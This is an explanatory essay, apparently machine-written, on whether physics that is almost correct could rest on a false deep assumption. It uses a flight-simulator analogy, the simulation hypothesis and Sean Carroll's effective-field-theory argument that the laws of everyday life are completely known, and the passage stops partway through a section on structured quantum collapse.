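# The simulation hypothesis and radical error in physics: could one discovery overturn a theory that seems almost correct?

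## What it means to call physics nearly correct, and how it could still be badly wrong

Modern physics predicts the outcome of almost every measurement that people can make in ordinary conditions, and some physicists have concluded that the laws of everyday life hold no more surprises. Others, mostly philosophers but also some physicists, take seriously the idea that the world is a computer simulation, or that it obeys some principle nobody has thought of yet. Both groups could be right, because a theory can pass every test so far and still rest on a false assumption that those tests didn't cover. Whether this should trouble a physicist depends largely on what "correct" means.

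An invented case makes the problem easier to see. Imagine a woman who has lived since birth inside a flight simulator. She has a cockpit, controls, instruments and screens where the windows would be, and nobody has told her that there is anything else. She has decades to spend and she likes measuring things. She varies the speed, the height and the tilt of the wing, and she finds that the lift L always follows the rule

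L = ½ ρ v² S C

where ρ is the density of the air, v the airspeed, S the area of the wing and C a coefficient that depends on the angle at which the wing meets the air. If she doubles the speed, the lift goes up four times. She works out C to ten digits for every angle she can fly at, and the rule has never failed her. Her explanation is that air streams over the wing and pushes it up. In fact there is no wing and no stream of air. A processor in the next room evaluates the formula many times a second and moves the needles. The next room also has a pause button, which the technicians have never pressed in her lifetime.

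### Three senses of "correct"

A theory is *accurate* in a domain (a range of conditions) if its predictions hold there. It is *complete* in that domain if nothing it leaves out affects what happens there. It is *fundamental* if it describes what exists at the deepest level. The pilot's rule is accurate but neither complete nor fundamental.

Accuracy is the most modest of these. In *Probing the Improbable*, a paper about how far to trust scientific estimates of very unlikely disasters, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) prefer to call a theory "adequate" if it predicts the relevant features of a system at the precision someone needs. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes but useless for electron orbitals. A theory is therefore accurate over some range of conditions and to some number of digits, which doesn't guarantee that it holds outside that range. The physicist Carroll (2021)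 makes this point with Newton's law of gravity in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*. Nothing in the inverse-square law marks where it stops working. As far as anyone could tell in advance, it might have failed for very weak forces, fast-moving bodies or antimatter. It turned out to fail where gravity is strong, as the orbit of Mercury shows.

The pause button shows why an accurate theory need not be complete. If a technician presses it while the aircraft is flying at an ordinary speed and height, the aircraft stops in mid-air, and nothing in the pilot's aerodynamics allows for that. If her predictions held everywhere in the domain, nothing else could affect the things she predicts, but nobody can check everywhere. Her tests only sample the domain, and her successes all come from occasions when nobody pressed the button. The claim that her theory is complete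 covers all the other occasions as well, so it needs further argument.

If the technicians remove the button and weld the door shut, nothing else can interfere with ordinary flight, so the pilot's rule becomes complete for it. There is still no air. So a theory can be complete in its domain without being fundamental. Carroll argues that the Core Theory (the Standard Model of particle physics together with general relativity for weak gravitational fields) is "accurate and complete within the everyday-life regime". Carroll leaves open whether physics is close to a theory of everything, and the argument does not depend on the answer. The deepest theory might involve things that behave like particles and fields at low energies but are otherwise quite unlike them. Carroll deliberately does not claim that nothing lies underneath the particles, so the argument should not be cited as proof of that.

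### Radical model error

Most errors physicists make are less radical. If the pilot has written down 1.21 for a coefficient that should be 1.12, she will find the mistake when she measures it again. Such mistakes can last a long time. Ord and colleagues mention that biologists counted 48 human chromosomes instead of 46 for more than thirty years. Still, the correction changed only that number and not the surrounding biology.

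Someone who makes a bad approximation, unlike someone who uses a wrong number, usually knows about it. If the pilot ignores the compression of air, the term she drops grows roughly as the square of the ratio of her airspeed to the speed of sound, and reaches a few per cent when that ratio is three tenths. She can therefore work out from her own theory when the approximation stops being reliable. A missing small correction is harder to spot, but it can be found in the errors it causes. Damp air is slightly lighter than dry air, so if she has forgotten about humidity, the differences between her predictions and her readings will vary with the humidity, and adding a term for it will remove them.

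*Radical model error* is an error in an assumption that all of a theory's estimates share, so the theory's own error bars do not show it. The pilot's belief in the stream of air is an example. She took every reading to be a measurement of airflow, and an eleventh digit would not change that. More data need not help either. If she takes n measurements, each with an independent scatter of σ and the same shared error of size b, she reports an error bar of σ/√n for the average, but the average typically misses the truth by about √(σ²/n + b²). With σ = 1, b = 5 and a hundred measurements, she reports an uncertainty of 0.1 and is wrong by about 5.

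Experimenters know the mild form of this problem well. A badly calibrated instrument produces b, and they can detect it with a second instrument of a different design. In the radical form, all the pilot's instruments, and all her ways of interpreting them, depend on the same assumption. The readings may also show no error. For the missing air, b is zero because the needles stand exactly where air would have put them, and for the pause button it has been zero every day so far.

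Ord and colleagues give a general reason why such errors go unnoticed. When an expert calculates the probability of an event, the result is the probability of that event *if the argument behind the calculation is sound*. An argument can allow for a flaw in one of its parts, for instance by including a second route to the same conclusion, but it cannot fully allow for the chance that it is itself flawed. That would take another argument, which would have the same limitation.

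A prediction in physics can be wrong because of an error in the calculation, the model or the theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 involved a model error. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physical theory, but their model of the explosion left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which then supplied the bulk of the energy. Their predicted range covered uncertainty about the reactions in the model, but not the possibility that the model had left one out.

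Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth went wrong at the level of theory. Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat to estimate an age of 20 to 40 million years. The modern figure is about 4.5 billion, more than a hundred times the top of Kelvin's range. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to radioactive heating. Leaving it out today would be a modelling mistake, but radioactivity was unknown in Kelvin's day, so more careful modelling would not have included it. Of the three cases, this one most resembles the worry about present-day physics.

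A radical error in a theory may produce only a tiny error in its predictions. When Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, the astronomers Adams and Leverrier kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers then tried the same remedy on Mercury, whose orbit drifted slightly from the predictions, and postulated a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts, the drift had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein replaced Newton's account of gravity. Before they were explained, both discrepancies seemed to need only a small correction. A failed prediction shows that at least one assumption is wrong, but physicists have to guess which.

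### A simulated world and an unknown principle

The *simulation hypothesis* is the hypothesis that the world we observe is, and always has been, produced by a computation running in an outer world, whose laws need not resemble ours. The computer scientist Aaronson argues in *On whether we're living in a simulation* that even if our physics turned out to include processes no computer could carry out, a larger universe with uncomputable physics of its own might still be simulating us. The philosopher Chalmers (2003) gave an early statement of the hypothesis in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*. The words "always has been" matter there, because someone connected to a simulation only yesterday would remember a different world and could be wrong about it. Much of the present interest comes from Nick Bostrom's argument that simulated minds may vastly outnumber unsimulated ones. In *Taking the simulation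 hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) still holds that we cannot rule the hypothesis out.

If we live in a simulation, then according to Chalmers's earlier essay, quarks, electrons and photons are made of bits that follow an algorithm, and the bits may perhaps be made of something further. Electrons would still exist, much as molecules exist even though they consist of atoms, but the belief that electrons are fundamental would be false.

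The flight simulator is an imperfect analogy here because the pilot's body and brain are outside the program. If a technician paused the program, the pilot would see the horizon freeze while she went on breathing. Chalmers calls this a "biosim" and distinguishes it from a pure simulation, in which the computer also simulates the observers' brains. Pausing a pure simulation would stop the observers too, so they wouldn't notice the pause.

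Much also depends on how accurately the computer runs the simulation. A *perfect simulation* carries out the physical laws exactly, everywhere and at all times, without intervention. A *shortcut simulation* saves resources by approximating the laws or computing only part of the world in detail. Shortcuts might leave traces. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the possible traces of advanced civilisations, lists the limits of a finite computational grid, rounding errors in the working of physical laws, and computational savings that appear as quantum phenomena. These are suggestions about where to look, not findings. Chalmers notes that the creators of a simulated world might also interfere with it, although the simulation hypothesis does not imply that they do.

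The broader possibility is an *unknown principle*, something true of the world that physicists have left out because nobody has conceived of it. It need not involve computers. Radioactivity was an unknown principle when Kelvin did his calculation. John Stuart Mill wrote in the nineteenth century that besides the two hypotheses that may happen to fit the known facts, there are "probably a thousand more" that our minds are not equipped to think of. Philosophers now use the term *unconceived alternative* for a serious rival that fits the present evidence equally well but that no one has thought of yet.

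We could be living in a simulation, or physics could be missing a principle, even though every experiment so far came out as it did. In either case, the mistake would be in an assumption that all the estimates share. A perfect simulation would change no predictions, so physicists who learned of it could keep using the same equations. An unknown principle may change many predictions, and might make possible things that present physics rules out. Each new successful test leaves a little less room for an unknown principle that acts under the tested conditions, but it is no evidence against a perfect simulation, which is exactly as likely to pass the test as an unsimulated world. A simulation that takes shortcuts, or one whose operators interfere, is like an unknown principle in this respect, because some of the predictions of physics would fail.

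### What a scientific realist believes

How bad it would be to be wrong about the deepest level depends partly on what people believe when they accept a theory. *Scientific realism* is the view that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about unobservable things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* defines the observable as whatever a person can perceive with the unaided senses in good conditions, such as a planet or a platypus. Protons and proteins are therefore unobservable. A realist takes talk of protons literally, thinks that they exist whether or not anyone has a theory about them, and thinks that physics gives us knowledge of them. An opponent might use the same equations but believe only what they imply about observable things.

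The most popular argument for realism is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. If nothing like electrons existed, why would the theory of electrons work so well? The pilot could likewise argue that it would be a miracle if a rule based on the idea of flowing air were accurate to ten digits and there were no air. She would be wrong, because the rule works without air when programmers have copied the formula from real aerodynamics.

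This objection weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, realists are generally fallibilists, who accept that some of our best theories could turn out to be seriously mistaken but claim that there are still good grounds for believing them. How good those grounds are depends on how often theories that are far from the truth succeed anyway, and on how common true theories were to begin with, which nobody knows. (Critics who raise this second point say the miracle argument commits the base rate fallacy, like someone who interprets a positive medical test without considering how rare the disease is.) A realist can also reply that the pilot got a good deal right, since the lift on her instruments really does vary with the square of the speed. *Structural realism* develops this reply into the view that we should believe the relations a successful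 theory describes, but not its account of the things that stand in those relations.

Physicists are in the same position as the pilot, who cannot open the door and look. Are there still good reasons to think that the known laws of everyday life are complete, and would those reasons hold against a principle unlike any in present theories? If the world were a simulation, which of our beliefs about matter, space and time would be false? Could any observation settle whether we are in a simulation, and can people who might be inside one use the physics they learned there to argue about it? Is the mere possibility of a rival theory that fits all the evidence a reason to doubt the theory we have, or must someone produce the rival first? When earlier theories were overturned, how much was lost with them? How much credence (degree of belief from 0 to 1) should a careful person give to the catch-all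 hypothesis that no theory proposed so far is true?

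## The argument that the physics of everyday life is completely known

The pilot in the flight simulator had a rule that had never failed her, but she couldn't conclude from this that nothing else could affect her flight. Carroll thinks physicists can draw that kind of conclusion, at least for ordinary conditions. The idea first appeared in a blog post, *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood* (2010), which irritated enough readers that Carroll wrote two more posts defending it within about a week. The 2021 paper turned it into an argument with explicit premises.

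### The claim

The claim is about the rules that govern the particles and forces underlying everyday events. The "everyday-life regime" covers the energies, densities and temperatures that a typical person encounters. It includes sunlight, although conditions inside the Sun are not everyday ones. It excludes the early universe, the surroundings of black holes and neutron stars, and dark matter, which has no noticeable effect on people.

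1. At the level of particles, the laws underlying everyday life take the form of an *effective field theory*, a quantum field theory meant to hold only below a stated energy.
2. The Core Theory is a theory of this kind, and it agrees with every experiment so far in the everyday regime.
3. There are only two ways to change an effective field theory: alter how the known fields behave, or add new fields.
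4. An alteration large enough to matter in everyday life would go grossly against what physicists expect of effective field theories, and experiments limit it too.
5. Experiments also show that the particles of any new field must be too heavy, too weakly interacting or too rare to matter.
6. So we have good reason to believe that the laws underlying everyday life are completely known.

Carroll offers good reasons for the conclusion but no proof, since science doesn't deal in proofs. The conclusion also leaves room for a lot of ignorance. *Seriously, The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Really Are Completely Understood*, the second of the 2010 posts, compares knowing the laws to knowing the rules of chess. Someone can play badly without being wrong about the rules. Similarly, physicists can't explain high-temperature superconductivity, but nobody expects the explanation to require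 a new particle.

One reader of the first post asked how anyone could know this before deriving superconductivity, or consciousness, from the known laws. In his second post, Carroll addresses the same worry by comparing hypotheses. Brains are complicated, so we should expect not to understand them yet, and their complexity isn't evidence that their atoms obey different rules from other atoms. A single everyday phenomenon that visibly violated the Standard Model or general relativity would refute the claim, and Carroll knows of none. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on a track record, which the pilot also had.

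Laws are also only part of an explanation. To explain why eggs break but never reassemble, physicists must add that the universe began in a state of very low entropy (roughly, a highly ordered one). Carroll accepts this and replies that the Big Bang isn't part of everyday experience. That is a fair defence of a claim about laws, but it means the full explanation of why eggs never reassemble lies partly outside the everyday regime.

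The third post, *One Last Stab* (2010), contains the boldest version of the argument. Carroll predicts that in a thousand years scientists will still explain a solid table by its atoms and the electric forces between them. They may have found new layers beneath the atoms and forces, but he thinks the explanation won't have to mention those layers, and that no one will have discovered that electrons don't exist. The 2021 paper doesn't include this prediction about electrons, and its argument doesn't depend on it.

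According to a physicist's blog post, *Reductionism, emergence, and Sean Carroll* (2010), Robert Laughlin was saying much the same at Stanford fifteen years earlier, for a different purpose. The paper adds a reason, based on effective field theory, to trust the known laws even in conditions where nobody has tested them.

### How an effective field theory works

In quantum field theory the basic things are fields, which have a value at every point in space, and a particle is the smallest vibration a field can have. To calculate how two electrons scatter off each other, a physicist adds up contributions from every way it could happen, including ways in which other particles briefly appear and vanish. These *virtual* particles can have any energy, however high, so the sum includes energies at which nobody knows what exists, and it often comes out infinite.

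In the early 1970s the physicist Kenneth Wilson showed systematically why this ignorance matters so little. Physicists choose an energy Λ, the *cutoff*, higher than any they want to describe. They split each field into vibrations above and below Λ and sum over the high-energy ones first, which is called integrating them out. This leaves a theory of the low-energy vibrations alone, in which the high-energy ones affect only the values of the constants and add some extra terms. Choosing a different Λ changes the constants but not the predictions.

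Physicists can't do this sum for unknown physics. But the result must have a certain form, so they write down every term that the known symmetries allow and measure the constants that matter. In his 1996 talk *The Triumph and Limitations of Quantum Field Theory*, Gross uses the atomic nucleus as an example. At billions of electronvolts (an electronvolt, or eV, is the energy an electron gains when accelerated through one volt), physicists describe the nucleus with quarks and gluons. At millions of electronvolts, they can use protons, neutrons and mesons instead. At a few electronvolts, chemists can treat the nucleus as a charged point and ignore quarks.

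The extra terms are small at low energies, and a single exchange of a heavy particle shows why. Suppose two particles interact by passing a particle of mass M between them. In units where mass and energy are interchangeable, the exchange contributes a factor of about g²/(E² + M²), where g is the strength of the coupling and E the energy scale of the encounter. A photon has no mass, so its factor is g²/E². If the couplings are similar, the heavy exchange is smaller than the photon's by

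E²/(E² + M²) ≈ (E/M)²

when E is far below M. The weak nuclear force really does behave like this. Its coupling is about as strong as that of electromagnetism, but the particles that carry it have masses of 80 to 91 billion eV, which makes it feeble at ordinary energies.

Counting units gives the same result without any assumption about what the heavy physics is. Carroll illustrates this with one field φ, measured in units of energy. Every term in its potential energy density must come to energy to the fourth power, so the general form is

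V = ½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + (c₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (c₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …

where the c's are plain numbers. In a process of energy E the field has a size of roughly E. The φ⁶ term is then smaller than the φ⁴ term by about (c₆/c₄)(E/Λ)², and later terms are smaller still. The φ⁵ term loses only one power of E/Λ, but in the Standard Model the symmetries allow just one kind of term like that, and it affects the masses of neutrinos. For ordinary matter the square is what counts.

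### The numbers, and the assumption behind them

For the Core Theory, Carroll sets the cutoff at 10¹¹ eV. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN collides protons at 10¹³ eV, but the protons' many constituents share that energy, so 10¹¹ eV is a reasonable estimate of the energy of the individual collisions that physicists have explored thoroughly.

Everyday energies are far lower. Pulling the electron out of a hydrogen atom takes 13.6 eV, and breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 eV. A proton in a speeding bullet has about 0.01 eV of kinetic energy. The whole bullet has far more, but the relevant measure is energy per particle. Nuclear reactions involve higher energies, and the fusion of deuterium with tritium releases 1.8 × 10⁷ eV. Carroll allows some margin and puts the top of the everyday regime at 10⁹ eV.

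At the highest energies in the regime, E/Λ is 10⁻², so a term proportional to (E/Λ)² makes a difference of about one part in 10⁴. In chemistry, at about 10 eV, E/Λ is 10⁻¹⁰ and the difference is about one part in 10²⁰, which is too small for chemists ever to notice.

These figures are based on the assumption that the c's are of order one, meaning neither huge nor tiny. Gross makes the same assumption and adds in brackets "what else could they be?" Carroll calls it a "natural" expectation, admits that it deserves more philosophical scrutiny, and points out that it holds in model theories where physicists know the high-energy physics and can calculate the coefficients. The margin is enormous for chemistry, where c₆ would have to be around 10¹⁸ to change an energy by one per cent. At the top of the regime a coefficient of 100 would be enough, so the argument there depends more on direct experimental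 limits.

Some coefficients certainly aren't of order one. Gross mentions that the extra terms could make protons decay. If such a term had a coefficient of order one and Λ were 10¹¹ eV, protons would decay in much less than a second. They don't, so either that coefficient is practically zero or the physics responsible for it lies at far higher energies. This exception helps Carroll, since an unexpectedly large coefficient would hurt the argument.

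A small term can still matter if no other term has the same effect. The first step of hydrogen fusion in the Sun, for example, depends on the weak force. Small effects can also add up. Gravity between two protons is about 10³⁶ times weaker than the electric force, and we notice it only because the Earth contains so many particles and all of them attract. Estimating a term's size is therefore not enough to show that it is negligible in everyday life, so Carroll needs experiments to rule out unknown forces that could matter in either of these ways.

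If the estimate holds, though, physicists know in advance where the Core Theory should fail, which they did not know for Newton's law of gravity. As long as quantum mechanics, relativity and locality hold, failures should appear at high energies. A physicist can therefore trust the Core Theory for a chemical reaction that nobody has tried, while the pilot had no comparable reason to trust her rule on a day when she hadn't tested it.

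### Unknown particles

If a new kind of particle were all around us, it could affect, say, the chemistry of the brain only by interacting with ordinary matter. Carroll calls the particle X and supposes that it affects electrons by exchanging some mediator, Y. Quantum field theory has a property called *crossing symmetry*, which relates this process to another one. The diagram of the interaction, turned on its side, shows an electron and a positron (the electron's antiparticle) annihilating into a Y, which then turns into an X and an anti-X. So if X can affect electrons, colliding electrons and positrons with enough energy can make X.

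An electrically charged or strongly interacting particle would have turned up long ago, so X would leave no track in a detector. Physicists can still look for it indirectly. The Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP), which preceded the LHC at CERN, made huge numbers of Z bosons. The more ways a Z can decay, the shorter its lifetime and the wider the spread in its measured energy. Physicists express the part of this spread due to invisible decays as a number of neutrino species. Three species are known, and LEP found 2.9840 ± 0.0082. A fourth would have brought the number close to 4, more than a hundred error bars away.

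Carroll concludes that no unknown particles lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV, half the mass of the Z, interact with ordinary matter at least as strongly as neutrinos do. That threshold is low, because neutrinos barely interact with matter. About ten trillion of them cross each square centimetre near the Earth every second, yet only about one interacts with an atom in your body in a lifetime. Carroll's inference is a little loose, because the width of the Z directly constrains only particles that a Z can decay into, and an X that interacted with electrons through its own mediator might barely affect it. Other collider searches that Carroll cites, including searches for collisions with missing energy, cover some of this gap.

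Heavier particles might be too heavy for colliders to produce, but there can't be many of them near us. If together they outweighed the dark matter, astronomers would have noticed their gravity. In the Solar System, this limits particles of mass m to about (3 × 10¹¹ eV)/m per litre. The limit is seven or eight per litre at 4 × 10¹⁰ eV, where the LEP limit stops, and three at 10¹¹ eV. A litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, so it is hard to see how three such particles could noticeably affect it.

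### Unknown forces

A very light particle could interact too weakly for any collider to find and still produce a noticeable force, as gravity does, because the contributions of many particles add up. Experimenters usually look for such a *fifth force* as a change in the gravitational energy of two masses,

V(r) = −(G m₁m₂/r)(1 + α e^(−r/λ)),

where α is the strength of the new force compared with gravity and λ is its range. The range is inversely proportional to the mass of the particle that carries the force, and a mass of 0.2 eV gives about one micrometre. Beyond its range the force dies away quickly.

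The most sensitive instrument for ranges from a micrometre to a metre is the torsion balance, a weight hanging on a thin wire that twists under a very small sideways pull. *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law* (Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki, 2026) describes one at the University of Washington. Platinum disks with a repeating pattern hang from an 83-centimetre wire, and matching disks turn underneath, as little as 52 micrometres away. A thin gold-coated membrane between them blocks electric forces. An extra attraction between the disks would twist the wire in time with the passing pattern.

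The strengths in the table come from Carroll and are based mostly on data published in 2009. The methods and the newer centimetre-scale limit come from Murata and colleagues.

| Range of the force | Tightest limits come from | What room is left |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 m | Geophysics and astronomy | Less than a thousandth of gravity |
| 1 mm to 1 m | Torsion balances | Less than a thousandth of gravity, and a ten-thousandth at centimetres |
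| 1 µm to 1 mm | Torsion balances | Weaker than gravity above 100 µm; up to 10⁹ times gravity at 1 µm |
| 10 nm to 1 µm | Forces between closely spaced surfaces | More than 10⁹ times gravity, but a tiny fraction of the electric force |
| 10 pm to 10 nm | Scattering of slow neutrons | At 100 pm, less than a millionth of the electric force |
| Under 10 pm | The LHC | Too short to reach from one atom to the next |

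At a distance of one micrometre, a force 10⁹ times as strong as gravity would be only 10⁻²⁷ of the electric force between two charged particles, and much weaker than the leftover electric forces between neutral objects. At the size of an atom, a force one millionth as strong as the electric force would contribute about 10⁻⁵ eV, well below the roughly 0.025 eV of random thermal motion at room temperature. An energy that small might matter in spectroscopy, but it would not affect how a cell works.

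Searches since 2009 have tightened these limits. Murata and colleagues report a thousandfold improvement at around 100 nanometres and no confirmed deviation at any range. A light new particle that couples to protons and neutrons would carry heat out of a neutron star. In *Leading bounds on micro- to picometer fifth forces from neutron star cooling*, Fiorillo, Lella and colleagues (2025) used the cooling of isolated neutron stars to set the strictest limits so far on forces carried by such particles at ranges between about a micrometre and a picometre.

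The same experiments also constrain the idea that space has extra dimensions curled up too small to see. If there were two, gravity would depart from the inverse-square law at short distances. Murata and colleagues conclude from LHC data that this departure can begin only below about 4 micrometres, compared with a limit of 23 micrometres ten years earlier. Finding two more dimensions would be a major discovery in physics, but it would not affect everyday things such as how a table stands up.

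### The muon

For about twenty years, the best-known hint against the Standard Model came from the muon, a heavier and short-lived relative of the electron. A muon is a tiny magnet, and a number called g measures its magnetism. In the simplest theory g is exactly 2, but virtual particles raise it slightly. Every kind of particle contributes, known or not, so a mismatch between the measured and predicted values of a = (g − 2)/2 could reveal a new one. An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory found a mismatch, which grew to about 3.5 standard deviations as the theory improved.

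*Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) gives the last result from the successor experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago. The world average is now a = 0.001165920715, with an uncertainty of 145 in the last three digits. The current prediction is 0.00116592033, with an uncertainty of 62 in the last two. The difference is about 0.6 of the combined uncertainty, so the measurement and the prediction agree.

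The prediction changed while the measurement stayed the same. The hard part of the calculation is the effect of virtual quarks and gluons. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) recounts that in 2020 theorists used collision data to estimate the main part of this effect as 6931 ± 40, in units of 10⁻¹¹. In 2025 they switched to a direct calculation from the theory, which gives 7132 ± 61. The difference is five times the uncertainty stated in 2020. Nobody has yet explained why the two methods disagree, and the collision data also disagree among themselves, so CERN Courier's *Fermilab's final word on muon g-2* (2025) calls the anomaly "severely undermined" but not settled.

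This removes a possible problem for the Standard Model, but Carroll's argument never depended on that. The old mismatch was about two parts in a million of a small number. Aguillard and colleagues note that in most theories with a heavy new particle, muons are about 43,000 times more sensitive to it than electrons are, and everyday matter contains electrons, not muons. If the anomaly had survived, physicists would have had a new particle to look for, but chemistry would not have changed. The newer results don't require changes to any of the six steps, and the step about unknown forces is stronger than it was in 2021.

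### Has every generation thought the same?

In *Physics of Everday Life* (2019), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow objects that leading minds in many eras could have said they knew the physics of everyday life. The ancient Greeks probably believed they did, and so did physicists after Newton. Fortnow adds that everyday life itself changes. It now includes satellite navigation, which relies on relativity, and computer chips, which needed other new science. With more physics, it might include a teleporter.

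Critics of the 2010 posts had made a similar complaint. Science 2.0's *why physicists are smug* cited the Munich professor Philipp von Jolly. He advised the young Max Planck, who later started the quantum revolution, against physics because he thought almost everything in it had already been discovered.

Carroll had answered the main objection nine years before Fortnow made it. He argued that a century ago, anyone could have named everyday facts that physics couldn't explain. Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism didn't explain why the Sun shines or why tables are solid. According to Carroll, no such facts remain today. Earlier physicists may have felt just as confident, he argued, but they were ignoring obvious evidence.

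The pseudonymous blog post *We Know All the Laws Underlying Everyday Phenomena* (2010) accepts this for 1910 but not for 1880. In 1880, physicists didn't fully understand sunlight or solid matter either, but they had little reason to think they would need new laws to explain them. The blogger still believes Carroll is right, but with less confidence. I think this is a good reply, and it can be developed further.

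In 1880 geologists and biologists already thought the Earth's history required far more time than Kelvin's physics allowed. This was evidence of a missing physical law, but to physicists it looked like a mistake by the geologists and biologists. A present-day puzzle that physicists attribute to complexity could also be evidence of a missing law.

Fortnow's point about technology is easier to answer, because the 2021 paper defines the everyday regime by energy per particle, not by what people own. That regime includes satellite navigation and computer chips, so the Core Theory covers both. Fortnow also doubts that physicists know enough to say whether large quantum computers are possible. Carroll counts quantum computing as a new use of laws that physicists have known for more than half a century, and suggests that the pion, discovered in 1947, was arguably the last discovery in fundamental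 physics to find a technological use. Particles still to be found either take enormous accelerators to produce and vanish almost at once, or barely interact with anything, so if this is right, new physics won't make the teleporter possible.

The better answer to the historical objection is that physicists in 1880 had no counterpart of the cutoff. Their theories worked, but they had no account of where those theories would stop working. Physicists now have one, but it comes from quantum field theory and is only as reliable as that framework. Classical physics broke down inside the atom, at energies of a few electronvolts, where a limit on high energies would not have led anyone to expect a failure.

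## Whether the argument covers a principle outside quantum field theory

Carroll's confidence about untried chemical reactions depends on the cutoff, which is part of quantum field theory. If nature also obeys a principle that no quantum field theory contains, an estimate made within the framework may not apply to that principle. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on the first of his six steps, that the laws underlying everyday life take the form of an effective field theory, and that step needs its own argument.

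### Weinberg's folk theorem

The argument that Carroll relies on has four assumptions:

- Quantum mechanics holds: a system's state fixes the probability of every measurement result, and these probabilities always add up to one.
- Lorentz invariance holds: the laws are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity, as in special relativity.
- Cluster decomposition holds: experiments far apart give unrelated results, unless someone linked them beforehand.
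- At low energies the theory describes particle-like excitations, meaning disturbances that travel and collide as particles do.

In his 1996 talk *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?*, the physicist Steven Weinberg sketched an argument that has quantum fields and antiparticles as consequences. It starts with states containing any number of particles, and with operators that add or remove a particle. These operators can express any operation on the states, so this step involves no physics yet. Cluster decomposition then restricts the interactions, and the natural way to satisfy it is to make the interaction energy a sum of contributions from each point in space. Lorentz invariance restricts the interactions further. If no light signal could connect two events, observers can disagree about which came first, so the order must not affect the result. To guarantee this, the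 theory has to pair each operator that removes a particle with one that creates its antiparticle. Such a pair, defined at every point of space and time, is a quantum field.

Weinberg acknowledged several gaps in the argument. It treats interactions as small corrections, and massless particles such as the photon complicate it. He had not proved a theorem and did not know how to state one in general. String theory is a counterexample to the strong version, since it satisfies the principles without being a field theory in four-dimensional spacetime. Weinberg therefore settled for the weaker claim that if a quantum theory looks Lorentz invariant and satisfies cluster decomposition at sufficiently low energies and large distances, it will very likely look like a quantum field theory at sufficiently low energies. He called this a "folk theorem", Arthur Wightman's phrase, because physicists had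 good reason to believe it but no proof. String theory is consistent with this claim, and Weinberg knew of no counterexample. *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (Butterfield, 2014) quotes Weinberg's remark that a physical system which no quantum field theory could describe "would be a sensation".

The weaker version is enough for Carroll, who allows that strings or a discrete spacetime may lie under the known fields. It also differs from Wilson's approach. According to *Unified Yet Non-fundamental* (Rivat, 2026), Wilson thought of an effective theory as a coarse-grained approximation to a more fundamental one. Weinberg, working on low-energy collisions of pions with protons and neutrons in 1966–68, came to think of it as the fullest expression of certain symmetry principles, whatever lies beneath them. Someone who follows Weinberg doesn't have to assume that the deeper theory is a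 field theory.

However, the folk theorem applies only at "sufficiently" low energies and doesn't specify how low. It would still hold if field theory became accurate only at energies below those of chemistry. Carroll's figure of 10¹¹ eV comes from colliders, not from the theorem. Weinberg's derivation also concerns particles that meet in otherwise empty space and then fly apart. He pointed out that at ordinary temperatures they collide with something else before they can get away. Physicists apply the same fields to the warm, crowded matter of everyday life, but there they rely on success in practice as well as on the theorem.

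### Forces that depend on arrangement

Carroll describes three loopholes in the argument and adds that there may be others. One is a force that depends on how matter is arranged. Arrangement already matters in ordinary physics. An iron bar, for example, attracts a nail strongly when the magnetism of its atoms lines up, and hardly at all when it points in random directions. But the bar's field is still the sum of the fields of its particles. The force Carroll imagines would not be such a sum. Electrons, protons and neutrons would produce it when arranged as a human brain but not when arranged as a cantaloupe.

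An effective field theory allows interactions that need several particles at once, but it makes them extremely weak. If n electrons have to meet at a point, dimensional analysis gives the interaction a coefficient proportional to 1/Λ³ⁿ⁻⁴, so its effects shrink roughly as (E/Λ)³ⁿ⁻⁴. With E at 10 eV and Λ at 10¹¹ eV, this factor is 10⁻²⁰ for two electrons, 10⁻⁵⁰ for three and 10⁻⁸⁰ for four. A force that needed a whole brain's worth of particles could be noticeable only if it violated the locality that this calculation assumes.

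The experiments in the previous section are poor tests for such a force. A force that appears only in brains would not act on the disks of a torsion balance, for example. Carroll knows of no careful investigation of such a force and sees little motivation for one. Better evidence would come from measuring whether the molecules in living tissue move as the known forces predict. Anyone proposing the force would also have to explain where its energy comes from. The main evidence against it is therefore indirect. Locality has worked everywhere physicists have tested it, and no known fact about brains requires an exception.

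Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, raises a milder possibility, that small-scale behaviour might result from constraints at larger scales. Physicists usually assume that large-scale behaviour depends entirely on small-scale behaviour, but Adlam argues that quantum field theory doesn't require this, because the equations relating the two scales can be run in either direction except at special points. Other philosophers think the equations run only one way in an effective theory, since averaging over high energies discards information. Even if Adlam is right, this would change which facts depend on which but would not by itself add a force to the Core Theory.

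### Patterns in quantum outcomes

Carroll's second loophole is that quantum systems might "collapse" towards particular measurement results in a structured way. Quantum theory assigns each possible result a number called an amplitude, and the square of its size gives the probability. Beyond this rule, called the Born rule, the result is supposed to be random. Most people who have studied structured collapse were trying to explain consciousness.

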